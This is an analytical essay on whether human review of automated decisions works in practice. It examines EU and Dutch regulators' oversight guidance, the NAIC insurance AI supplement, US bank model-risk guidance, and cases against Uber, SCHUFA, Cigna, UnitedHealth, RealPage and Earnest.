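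The checklist builds on the EDPS's 2025 report, which examines common but mistaken assumptions about human oversight. One is that the people overseeing a system have the authority to change its results. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The checklist therefore calls for job descriptions that state explicitly that operators can override the system. Operators should also be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault.

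Several checklist items come close to the tests that would show whether reviewers are independent. Under the heading of vigilance aids, the EDPS suggests regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided the exercise does not harm operators' performance or affect members of the public. This is effectively a seeded-error test, but the checklist does not set a frequency or a pass mark. An institution whose operators catch 36 of 40 planted anomalies and one whose operators catch 9 can therefore both meet this item.

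Another item is to test periodically how operators decide without the system. Suppose a grants office gives its staff 200 old applications with known answers each January. In the first year they decide 170 correctly without the software and 180 with it. A year later they still decide 180 correctly with it, but only 150 without it. Ordinary performance figures would show no change, yet the staff have become more dependent on the software and may be less able to notice when it goes wrong. (The office would have to use equally difficult files each year, and check that the drop did not come from new recruits.)

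The checklist also recommends auditing a sample of decision logs, and gives 10% as an example rate. A fixed percentage can produce too small a sample at a small agency and an unnecessarily large one at a big institution. Suppose reviewers let a wrong recommendation through in 2% of cases. An agency that makes 200 decisions a year would audit 20 files and have about a two-in-three chance of finding none of these mistakes. An institution that makes 100,000 decisions would audit 10,000 files and find about 200 mistakes, probably more than it needs to understand the problem. It makes more sense to base the sample size on the number of mistakes the auditors need to see. The EDPS sensibly adds that the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes, because auditors who look only at refusals will never find a grant that should have been refused.

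The checklist limits workload through a maximum quota for each shift, and operators should have no other tasks while they oversee the system. The EDPS does not say what the quota should be. A limit of 40 files in an eight-hour shift allows 12 minutes a file, while a limit of 400 allows 72 seconds, and either would satisfy the item. An institution could set the quota by finding the pace at which operators begin to catch a smaller share of its planted anomalies.

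For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS suggests that more than one person oversee the decision independently and that the institution record how often they agree. The institution can measure agreement without knowing the right answers, so a high rate does not show that the decisions are correct. Suppose two officials decide the same 200 files and disagree on 30 without the software, but on only 6 after seeing its recommendation. The software may have helped both officials find the right answer, or it may have led both to the same wrong one. To find out which, the institution would have to examine some of the files on which the disagreement disappeared.

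The EDPS recommends that institutions re-evaluate their arrangements for human oversight whenever they update a system, a step missing from the American and European rules on model changes. It also recommends training exercises based on known failures, so after an update it would make sense to replace the old failures in those exercises with new ones.

The checklist includes the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as examples of performance measures. It does not separately list false alarms. To measure them, an institution would have to add ordinary cases to the planted-anomaly exercise and count how often operators override correct outputs.

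The EDPS also warns that a system is deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, and that institutions should not put such a system into production until they have dealt with the risks. The principle is sound, since review is a poor substitute for a decent model, but it gives managers who want to keep a system a reason to discourage overrides. They should judge the system by its error rate on independently checked cases, which operators cannot lower by overriding it less often.

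### The Dutch authority's questions

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), asks more about what a person adds to a decision than about how often the person catches errors. Its *Meaningful Human Intervention* is a consultation draft from March 2025, which the AP planned to revise later that year. The draft is for people who design or carry out human review. The AP based it on European guidelines, research, court decisions and its staff's experience, and says it is not a checklist because not every question suits every process.

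The draft has four parts, on the human, the technology and its design, the process, and governance. Many of its topics, including workload, authority, training, testing and automation bias, appear in the EDPS's work. The AP also covers algorithm aversion and the order in which a reviewer sees information.

The AP puts particular weight on information that the algorithm lacks. For example, an algorithm may mark a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, while a reviewer can see that the employee had a dentist's appointment. Another may flag an unusually large amount as possible fraud, while a person would see a misplaced comma. The AP considers that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot decide which information is relevant. This concern applies to a bank whose officers see only the data that produced the score, even if they read it carefully.

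An organisation can turn the AP's concern into a test. Suppose an employer gives reviewers 40 files with wrong recommendations. In 20, the mistake is visible in the software's own data, like the misplaced comma. In the other 20, the reviewer has to look elsewhere, for instance in the calendar that shows the dentist's appointment. If reviewers catch 15 of the first group but only 3 of the second, they are checking the software's work but adding almost nothing to it, which the overall catch rate of 45% would not show.

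The authority does not assume that more human judgement is always better. Reviewers may bring their own prejudices, and asking someone for more information can burden them, especially if the information is sensitive. It also recognises that people can find it hard to defend a sound judgement against a number. In its example, an interviewer doubts that a job applicant has leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer may start to doubt an opinion that is hard to put into words. Requiring written reasons only for overrides would make this worse.

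In another of the AP's examples, an intermediary assesses claims on behalf of insurers and tells both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to favour the policyholder too often. Those reviewers might have enough time, all the relevant documents and the formal power to override, so an examiner who checked only workload and access would find nothing wrong. The examiner would have to find the instruction, perhaps by interviewing reviewers without their managers present or by comparing how often they override refusals with how often they override payments.

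The AP also warns that detailed questions about human intervention can produce tunnel vision, because the decision may be unethical whoever makes it. No test of reviewers could show this, since they could catch and correct every mistake in a system that nobody should be running.

### The American insurance pilot

American states regulate insurance separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Since March 2026, 12 states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, have been trying out a set of questions about insurers' use of AI. Some states added the questions to examinations already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. NAIC had planned monthly meetings of state officials (*Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, 2026), but they met nearly every week, according to NAIC's August minutes.

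The questionnaire, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, is optional for regulators and has four exhibits. The NAIC prepared version 5.0 for public comment in September.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What it includes about people |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of AI systems and models in each area, and their uses | Models that "augment" or "automate" decisions about consumers |
| B | Governance, testing and vendor oversight | Whether there is a human in the loop, and any staff reductions |
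| C | Details of high-risk models, including version and last test date | Whether the model automates, augments or supports |
| D | Sources and types of data | None |

An automating system is defined as one that works without human intervention. An augmenting system suggests an answer or advises a person making a decision, and a supporting system provides information without suggesting a decision. The claims software in the water-damage example recommends that a handler refuse the claim, so it is an augmenting system.

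The insurer would give the same answer if its handlers spent 12 seconds on each claim and accepted every recommendation. The ICO would call such decisions solely automated, because it looks at whether the person considered the case. Under the NAIC's definitions, the system seems to count as augmenting as long as a person is involved. The exhibits include no questions about override rates or review times, which would help show whether handlers were considering the claims.

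The supplement's Exhibit A counts both augmenting and automating models as having a direct impact on consumers, so an insurer cannot remove a claims model from the count by having a handler review its recommendations. An insurer can more easily leave a model out of Exhibit C, which covers high-risk models, because the insurer sets the criteria for risk. However, regulators can ask the insurer to explain its risk assessment and provide a full list of its models.

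An examiner can also use Exhibit B to estimate how much time handlers have for each claim. According to the summary of changes in NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, version 5.0 adds guidance on the question about systems with a direct impact on consumers. Insurers should now state whether there is a human in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how they find and resolve errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. Suppose an insurer reports 120,000 claims a year and a reduction from 40 handlers to 15. If each handler works 1,600 hours a year, the time available for each claim has fallen from 32 minutes to 12. This doesn't prove that review has become worse, since the software may have taken over tedious work, but it gives the examiner a good reason to ask how long handlers spend on the evidence.

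The NAIC lets each state adapt the supplement, so states can add such questions. A state could ask for override rates, broken down by type of claim and by whether the software recommended payment or refusal. An insurer with a decent log could easily report these, along with how long handlers spent on each type of claim. The figures would be ambiguous on their own, but they would help an examiner decide which files to open.

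The rest of the supplement is more useful for checking changes to models. Insurers must say whether someone independent of the developers validates a model, give its version number and last test date, and describe how they monitor it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators are also looking at change histories and at whether an insurer can audit and explain an AI-generated outcome.

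Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the regulators in August that insurers should be able to show evidence of AI governance beyond a policy, and added that two companies with the same policy can govern AI very differently in practice. For human oversight, Imsirovic suggested an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process, and considered a dashboard that never leads to any change weak evidence. The comments were for discussion only and did not change AM Best's criteria for rating insurers.

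Asking an insurer for an example of an override can expose one that has none, but it reveals much less about an insurer that can provide one. Suppose the software gives wrong recommendations on 2% of 120,000 claims a year, or 2,400, and handlers override only 12 recommendations. The insurer could present the most impressive of the 12, even though at least 2,388 errors were not overridden. The examiner should therefore choose the cases, for example by asking for every override from one randomly selected week and a random sample of that week's acceptances. In reply to a question from Connecticut's commissioner, Imsirovic similarly recommended that regulators look for a pattern of evidence rather than a single document.

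The published papers contain a good deal about how the pilot ran but little about what the states learned about reviewers. The parent committee's August minutes, also from NAIC, report that states were learning about insurers' use of AI and giving feedback to clarify the supplement. The supplement provides for regulators to keep insurers' answers confidential. This confidentiality makes it easier for insurers to be frank but may leave customers unable to find out whether their insurer's human review works.

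The NAIC planned two more rounds of revision in the autumn before putting version 7.0 forward for adoption at its Fall National Meeting. NAIC's *2026 Charges* lists public discussions of the supplement on 8 October and 2 November, and a working group session at the Fall National Meeting on 16 November. It is unclear whether the commissioners adopted the final text there, and the questions in that text may differ from those in version 5.0.

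Connecticut, one of the pilot states, may go further on its own. Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* on 4 December that the state had proposed ongoing tests of insurers' AI and a requirement for mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. Ongoing tests would help detect a vendor's unannounced update. But unless a final rule also covers testing the handlers, an insurer could test the software every week without ever testing them.

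### Bank supervision

American bank regulators have also revised their approach to models but have said little about the people who use them. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced the main guidance on the subject, from 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

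The guidance describes good practice in building, validating and monitoring models. Its central check is "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and bring about changes. These experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight similarly include knowledge and power. But the experts in the guidance examine the model as a whole, whereas the loan officer reviews individual applications, such as the nurse's, and probably has no standing to alter the model.

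In the guidance, the loan officer is mainly a user of the model. The agencies say that feedback from users can improve a model and that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if people misuse it. They also accept that an urgent business need may sometimes lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider extra controls. Those people should include loan officers, because they would be reviewing recommendations from a model whose faults may not have been found yet.

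The sections on model use, validation and monitoring contain no instruction to count overrides or check whether they were right. The agencies recommend outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and a bank could apply the same method to its officers' overrides. Suppose officers approved 400 applicants whose scores were below the cut-off. The model predicted that 12% of them (48 people) would default, but only 7% (28 people) did. The officers seem to have chosen well, and they may have known something that the model should take into account. The selective-labels problem rules out the same check on applicants whom officers refused against the software's advice.

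The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. That guidance included an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance issues. Examiners used to have a separate document on the kind of score that loan officers see, and now have a general one on models.

The new definition of a model leaves out several tools that could influence the same officer. Suppose the bank uses a statistical credit score, a fixed rule that flags any applicant with less than a year at the same address, and a language model that summarises the file. The guidance covers the score but excludes simple rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The summary might leave out the nurse's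 work abroad and affect the decision more than the score does. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for excluded tools, and they plan to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner who finds that a bank has never validated its credit model therefore cannot object merely because the guidance recommends validation. In a footnote, the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The examiner would have to show, for example, that neglect of the model had endangered the bank's finances or that decisions based on it had broken the law.

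One reasonable argument for this approach is that a small bank with one simple model doesn't need the procedures of a global one. Another is that detailed requirements can lead banks to produce paperwork that nobody uses. The agencies repeatedly say that practices should vary with a bank's risks. But a wrong refusal may harm the applicant without threatening the bank. If officers wrongly turn down 300 creditworthy nurses, the bank loses some interest income but remains sound. Unless the refusals also break the law, a supervisor concerned mainly with the bank's safety has little reason to find them.

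European supervisors pay somewhat more attention to overrides in banks' capital models. Under the EBA's draft rules on model changes, a supervisor would receive notice when a bank changed its method for human overrides, but the notice would not show whether staff were right to override the ratings.

Some financial authorities question whether to rely on a person in the process. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a person in the process. The experiments and override records give this view some support. A senior manager responsible for the whole lending process can also order comparisons between groups of applicants, which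 an officer cannot make from single files.

Holding a senior manager accountable also avoids blaming the officer for a workload that somebody else set. But it does not replace a check on individual decisions. A manager who is responsible for 100,000 loans will not notice the payslip that contradicts one nurse's recorded income. Holding a manager responsible for a process that nobody measures also does little good, because the manager can sincerely report that all is well. Senior accountability and checks on individual decisions work better together if the manager has to know, and answer for, how many wrong recommendations the bank's reviewers catch.

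### Documents, operation and effect

These examinations differ in whether they test the design of oversight on paper, its operation in real cases, or its effect on decisions.

| Examination | Documents | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO's recruitment review | Employers' accounts of their process | Evidence of which candidates managers considered | No measure |
| EDPS's checklist | Roles, training, escalation | Log samples, override records, workload | Planted anomalies and decisions without the system, run by the institution |
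| AP's draft tool | Reviewers' authority and instructions | Questions about information, workload and routine | A topic on testing and monitoring, for the organisation to apply |
| NAIC's version 5.0 | Policies, lists of models, descriptions of human review | Any follow-up that a state adds | Tests of the model, with none of the reviewer |
| US bank guidance | Lists of models, validation records | Monitoring of the model | Outcomes of the model, with none for overrides |

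Of these examinations, only the ICO's review compared what organisations claimed about their reviewers with evidence of what the reviewers did, and published the result. The evidence did not support most employers' claims. Examinations that look only at documents could miss this problem, since an employer in the ICO's review could have truthfully answered that a person selected every candidate. The failure rate may be different among insurers and banks, whose reviewers may see fewer cases and have more at stake in each, but their written answers would look the same whether or not they had the problem.

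The EDPS's recommended tests could show an effect, but an institution that runs its own test could make it too easy by planting only obvious errors. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the test cases itself. It could draw them from real mistakes recorded in the complaints and appeals that organisations have upheld.

Suppose an insurer has upheld 200 complaints about refused claims where the software recommended refusal and a handler agreed. The regulator picks 60 of these claims at random. The insurer changes the names and other identifying details, mixes the claims with 300 whose recommendations an independent panel has confirmed as correct, and gives them all to handlers who did not work on the originals. It then tells the regulator how many wrong recommendations and how many correct ones the handlers overrode.

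Mistakes found through complaints would be unrepresentative. Customers rarely complain about a payment they should not have received, and people who don't understand a refusal may never challenge it. Handlers also missed all of these mistakes the first time, so the set would probably be harder than average and the catch rate would look worse than it is in daily work. The regulator could correct for both problems by adding some mistakes from a random audit of closed claims. Even without them, it could repeat the test with a fresh selection after the insurer had given handlers more time or a better screen, and see whether they caught more.

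## What court cases and enforcement have revealed

An organisation can describe its human review to a regulator in its own words, but in court it may have to prove that its reviewers did what it claims. In a 2023 Amsterdam case, Uber failed to prove this for three of four drivers. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as the decision itself. American cases have revealed internal details about health insurers and rent-setting software, but much of what the public knows about the reviewers in those cases still comes from allegations and replies to them.

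### Uber's fraud team

Four drivers lost access to Uber's app after the company accused them of fraud. Uber said its software only picked out suspicious behaviour, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

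The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this account for three of the drivers in April 2023. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the appeal court reversed the lower court by finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three dismissals were therefore solely automated and breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

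Uber won the remaining driver's case because it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which the court thought made actual human intervention plausible enough. Uber described the same process for all four drivers, so the outcome depended on what Uber could show about each driver.

The ruling establishes only that Uber failed to show that its employees had given the other three drivers any thought, not that they hadn't. A log of what each employee opened and concluded might have supported Uber's defence or defeated it. The interview is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks, since an employee can conduct one after making up their mind. Suppose Uber interviewed 200 drivers whom the software had flagged. The interviews probably mattered if Uber cleared 60 of them, but may have been as symbolic as the paper reviews if it cleared none.

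The court also rejected the interviewed driver's claim to an explanation, holding that the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic is limited to solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises this narrow reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The criticism seems right, because a driver who wants to persuade a human reviewer that the software is wrong needs to know what the software found.

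Where the right did apply, the court required the companies to disclose which factors influenced a decision and how much weight each carried, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. It did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold everything. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

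The court ruled the same day in a case three drivers had brought against Ola, another ride-hailing company, over access to their data, TaxiPoint reports. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court had found that Ola used a fully automated system to deduct money from one driver's earnings, according to LatestLaws. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, believed this was the first time a court had found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). On appeal, the Ola drivers won most of the information they wanted.

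### Suspensions before anyone looked

The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, went much further against Uber in August 2026, fining it €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events from 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, worked on the case and refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention".

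Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a person reviewed such accounts before any permanent removal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also said that the authority had examined policies Uber dropped years ago (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

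A later human review does not address the finding about temporary suspensions. If the software suspends a driver on Friday evening and an employee clears the driver on Monday, the driver has still lost a weekend's income. Only a review before the suspension would have prevented that. In cases of suspected fraud, however, a dishonest driver could keep overcharging passengers until an employee completed the review.

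Uber calls the fine disproportionate and points out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver, but the count of 126 excludes four of the five years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

The authority's case is simpler than the one in Amsterdam because the authority found that nobody took part in the decisions, so it did not have to judge how much a reviewer had contributed. A new class action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, makes a similar allegation about the software that sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. No court has ruled on those claims.

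### When a credit score is the decision

The Amsterdam judges examined what people did after the software produced its result, while the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide whether the result itself could count as the decision. An applicant the court calls OQ was refused a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely advised lenders, who made the decisions.

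The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. Producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, according to the operative part quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The court was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

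Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the legal duty therefore applies to the credit agency as well as the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The CJEU relied on the German court's description, under which a poor score led to refusal in almost every case (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It did not examine any lender's files or give a figure for how much reliance is too much. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores. If its officers would have refused 970 of them without seeing the scores, the score hardly matters. If they would have refused only 600, the score accounts for 380 refusals. The refusal rate is 98% either way, so a blind-first test, in which officers decide before seeing the score, would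 be much better evidence of how strongly the bank draws on it.

Whether a credit agency's scores count as automated decisions therefore depends on loan officers whom it doesn't employ and whose overrides it cannot see. An agency that wants to rely on their independence would need override figures from the banks that buy its scores, and those banks have little reason to share figures that look bad.

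The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contains a valid exception for such scoring. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The ruling helps applicants contest a score, but it does not settle what counts as drawing strongly on a score.

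### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, called PxDx, checked each test or procedure against a list of those Cigna covered for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not on the list, a doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch with many others. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

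Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and does not deny anyone care, since it runs after treatment. The company also described the system as simple sorting software, not AI.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read 50 medical files in ten seconds, so these doctors could not have been reviewing individual patients' records. A short review time for a single file would be more ambiguous. The average doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong. If Cigna's policy excluded a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who read the file might also have refused it. But a doctor who didn't read the file could not have noticed that a patient had an unusual reason for the test.

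Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and Georgetown Law's *Declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices*, a litigation tracker, lists the case as *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The ruling addressed whether the patients had stated a legal claim, so the reported figure of 1.2 seconds is not a judicial finding.

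### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns older people recovering in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. They had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of the federal health programme for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors to cut off coverage, although it had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

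UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a two-stage process. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists working with patients and facilities, can approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors who serve as medical directors. UnitedHealth maintains that only these directors issue denials, after an individual review and without relying on nH Predict.

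If this is accurate, it is a well-designed safeguard, because a coordinator who defers to the software can't deny anyone care. But the software could still influence the outcome by affecting how often patients are reviewed. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay, but says that they also use their own clinical judgement and that the law requires periodic assessments. Suppose each review carries a 5% chance of a wrong denial. The overall risk is then about 10% for a patient who has two reviews and about 19% for one who has four, even if the doctor who issues the denial has never seen the software's prediction.

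Targets could have a similar effect. The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that naviHealth managers had wanted employees to keep stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average across patients. A coordinator whose ten patients had a predicted total of 200 days would be allowed two extra days. If one patient needed five more days than predicted, the other nine would have to leave a total of three days early for the coordinator to meet the target. The coordinator would therefore have a reason to refer more cases to the doctors, although no rule requires anyone to follow the software in any particular case.

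Evidence about such pressure may be in UnitedHealth's files. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) settled a dispute about what the company had to give the plaintiffs. Most of the documents go back to 2017, two years before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth's plans, so that the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after.

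| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Software | How nH Predict works, its aims, and whether its design was meant to supplant doctors' decisions | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital stays | Company-wide revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
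| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Facilities | Policies for skilled nursing facilities | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |

The order also cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' case, but naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time as it introduced the software, and stricter managers could have raised the denial rate without any algorithm. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth never used nH Predict for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. Those hospitals could have served as a comparison, because a similar rise in denials there would suggest that the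 managers were the cause. The court considered the policies for those hospitals irrelevant to a claim about the software.

By February 2026 UnitedHealth had given the plaintiffs' lawyers more than 5,500 documents, totalling nearly 55,000 pages. So far the public record contains more argument about these documents than material from them. The judge dismissed several state-law claims in 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them, which left two claims based on the insurance contract. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence. No court had ruled on whether doctors or software made the denials.

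The plaintiffs' theory of loss is also unusual. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for their insurance because they did not receive the human review they were promised. On this theory, review is part of what the customer buys, and an insurer that skips it owes money even to people whose denials were medically correct. If the theory succeeds, insurers would have a financial reason to keep evidence that their reviewers do their work, or to stop promising review.

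The complaint also alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 0.2% of 100,000 denials led to an appeal, there would be 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. The share of the other 99,800 denials that were wrong could be high or low, since the patients who appeal are likely to have the strongest cases. The reversals show that the original review missed serious errors, but they don't give the error rate of the software or of the doctors.

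### State laws that require a clinician

Several states have responded by writing the clinician's role into law. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. That decision may be made only by a licensed physician or other competent health professional, who must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly". An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

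A law that only required a doctor's signature would have changed nothing at Cigna, where doctors already signed the refusals. The California and Arizona laws are better because they also specify what the doctor must do before signing. Signing a batch of 50 refusals in ten seconds would be hard to reconcile with either law. Neither sets a minimum review time or requires an insurer to measure how often its doctors catch wrong recommendations.

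These laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely displaces state regulation of Medicare Advantage, which is why the UnitedHealth plaintiffs lost most of their state-law claims. The nursing-facility patients in that case would therefore probably gain nothing from these state laws. A rule about who denies care also doesn't cover software that determines when a patient's care is reviewed.

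### Landlords who accept the recommended rent

In rent-setting, the main legal concern is whether landlords decide independently of one another. RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend prices and so helped them keep rents up together. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

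The department's complaint explains why that freedom might have little effect. A landlord could set the software to accept recommendations automatically within certain limits. A property manager who wanted a different price had to enter a business reason, and a RealPage pricing adviser could question it and take the disagreement to the manager's superior. A manager may therefore accept recommendations without believing they are right, like the counsellors in Poland's job centres, who had to justify each override in writing.

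These are allegations, and extra steps can have an innocent purpose. A landlord that owns thousands of apartments has good reason to stop a local manager from giving discounts to friends. But a procedure that makes it slow to lower a rent and easy to accept a higher one favours higher rents, whatever its purpose.

A high rejection rate wouldn't settle the matter either, because a recommended price can influence someone who rejects it. Suppose a manager would have charged $1,900 for an apartment, sees a recommendation of $1,980 and enters $1,970. The records show an override, but the rent is $70 higher than it would have been. The size of price changes therefore matters as well as their frequency, and the most useful comparison is with a price the manager chose before seeing the recommendation.

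The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage's software would no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. The company could still train its models on such data if the data were at least 12 months old, but the models could not use them to estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. It would also stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government in its case against landlords. RealPage did not admit liability.

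Most of these terms change what goes into the recommendation and require little of the person who receives it. That seems wise, because a manager who accepts every recommended price harms competition less if those prices are no longer based on rivals' current leases. A court could also check RealPage's data far more easily than it could check whether thousands of property managers make independent decisions.

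### Refusals by rule in Massachusetts and Hamburg

A case against the student lender Earnest shows how an automatic rule can take the reviewer out of a decision. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that, until 2023, it automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. The attorney general also alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The settlement requires testing and written controls on Earnest's use of AI.

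Better human review would have done little for these applicants, because loan officers had nothing to decide under the citizenship rule and could have seen the effect of the college default rate only by comparing groups.

In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. The authority reduced the fine because the company had cooperated. It had imposed the fine because the company did not give these customers adequate reasons when they asked, so the case is weak evidence about human review. Still, a company that cannot explain a refusal to the customer has probably not equipped its staff to correct one either.

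### Why litigated cases overstate failure

Lawsuits and leaks uncover details that organisations seldom publish, such as how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, what naviHealth expected of its coordinators and how a RealPage adviser could challenge a property manager. These details help explain why a reviewer with the formal power to disagree might not use it. A decision log would not show a length-of-stay target, and a company would be unlikely to mention one when describing its human review to a regulator.

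But people sue when they think something has gone badly wrong, so the cases are a poor guide to how common such failures are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 organisations have sham review and the other 900 have sound review. If one in ten of those with sham review ends up in court, and one in a hundred of those with sound review, there will be 10 cases about sham review and 9 about sound review. More than half of the organisations in court would have sham review, compared with a tenth of all organisations. Journalists add to the imbalance because careful review is less newsworthy.

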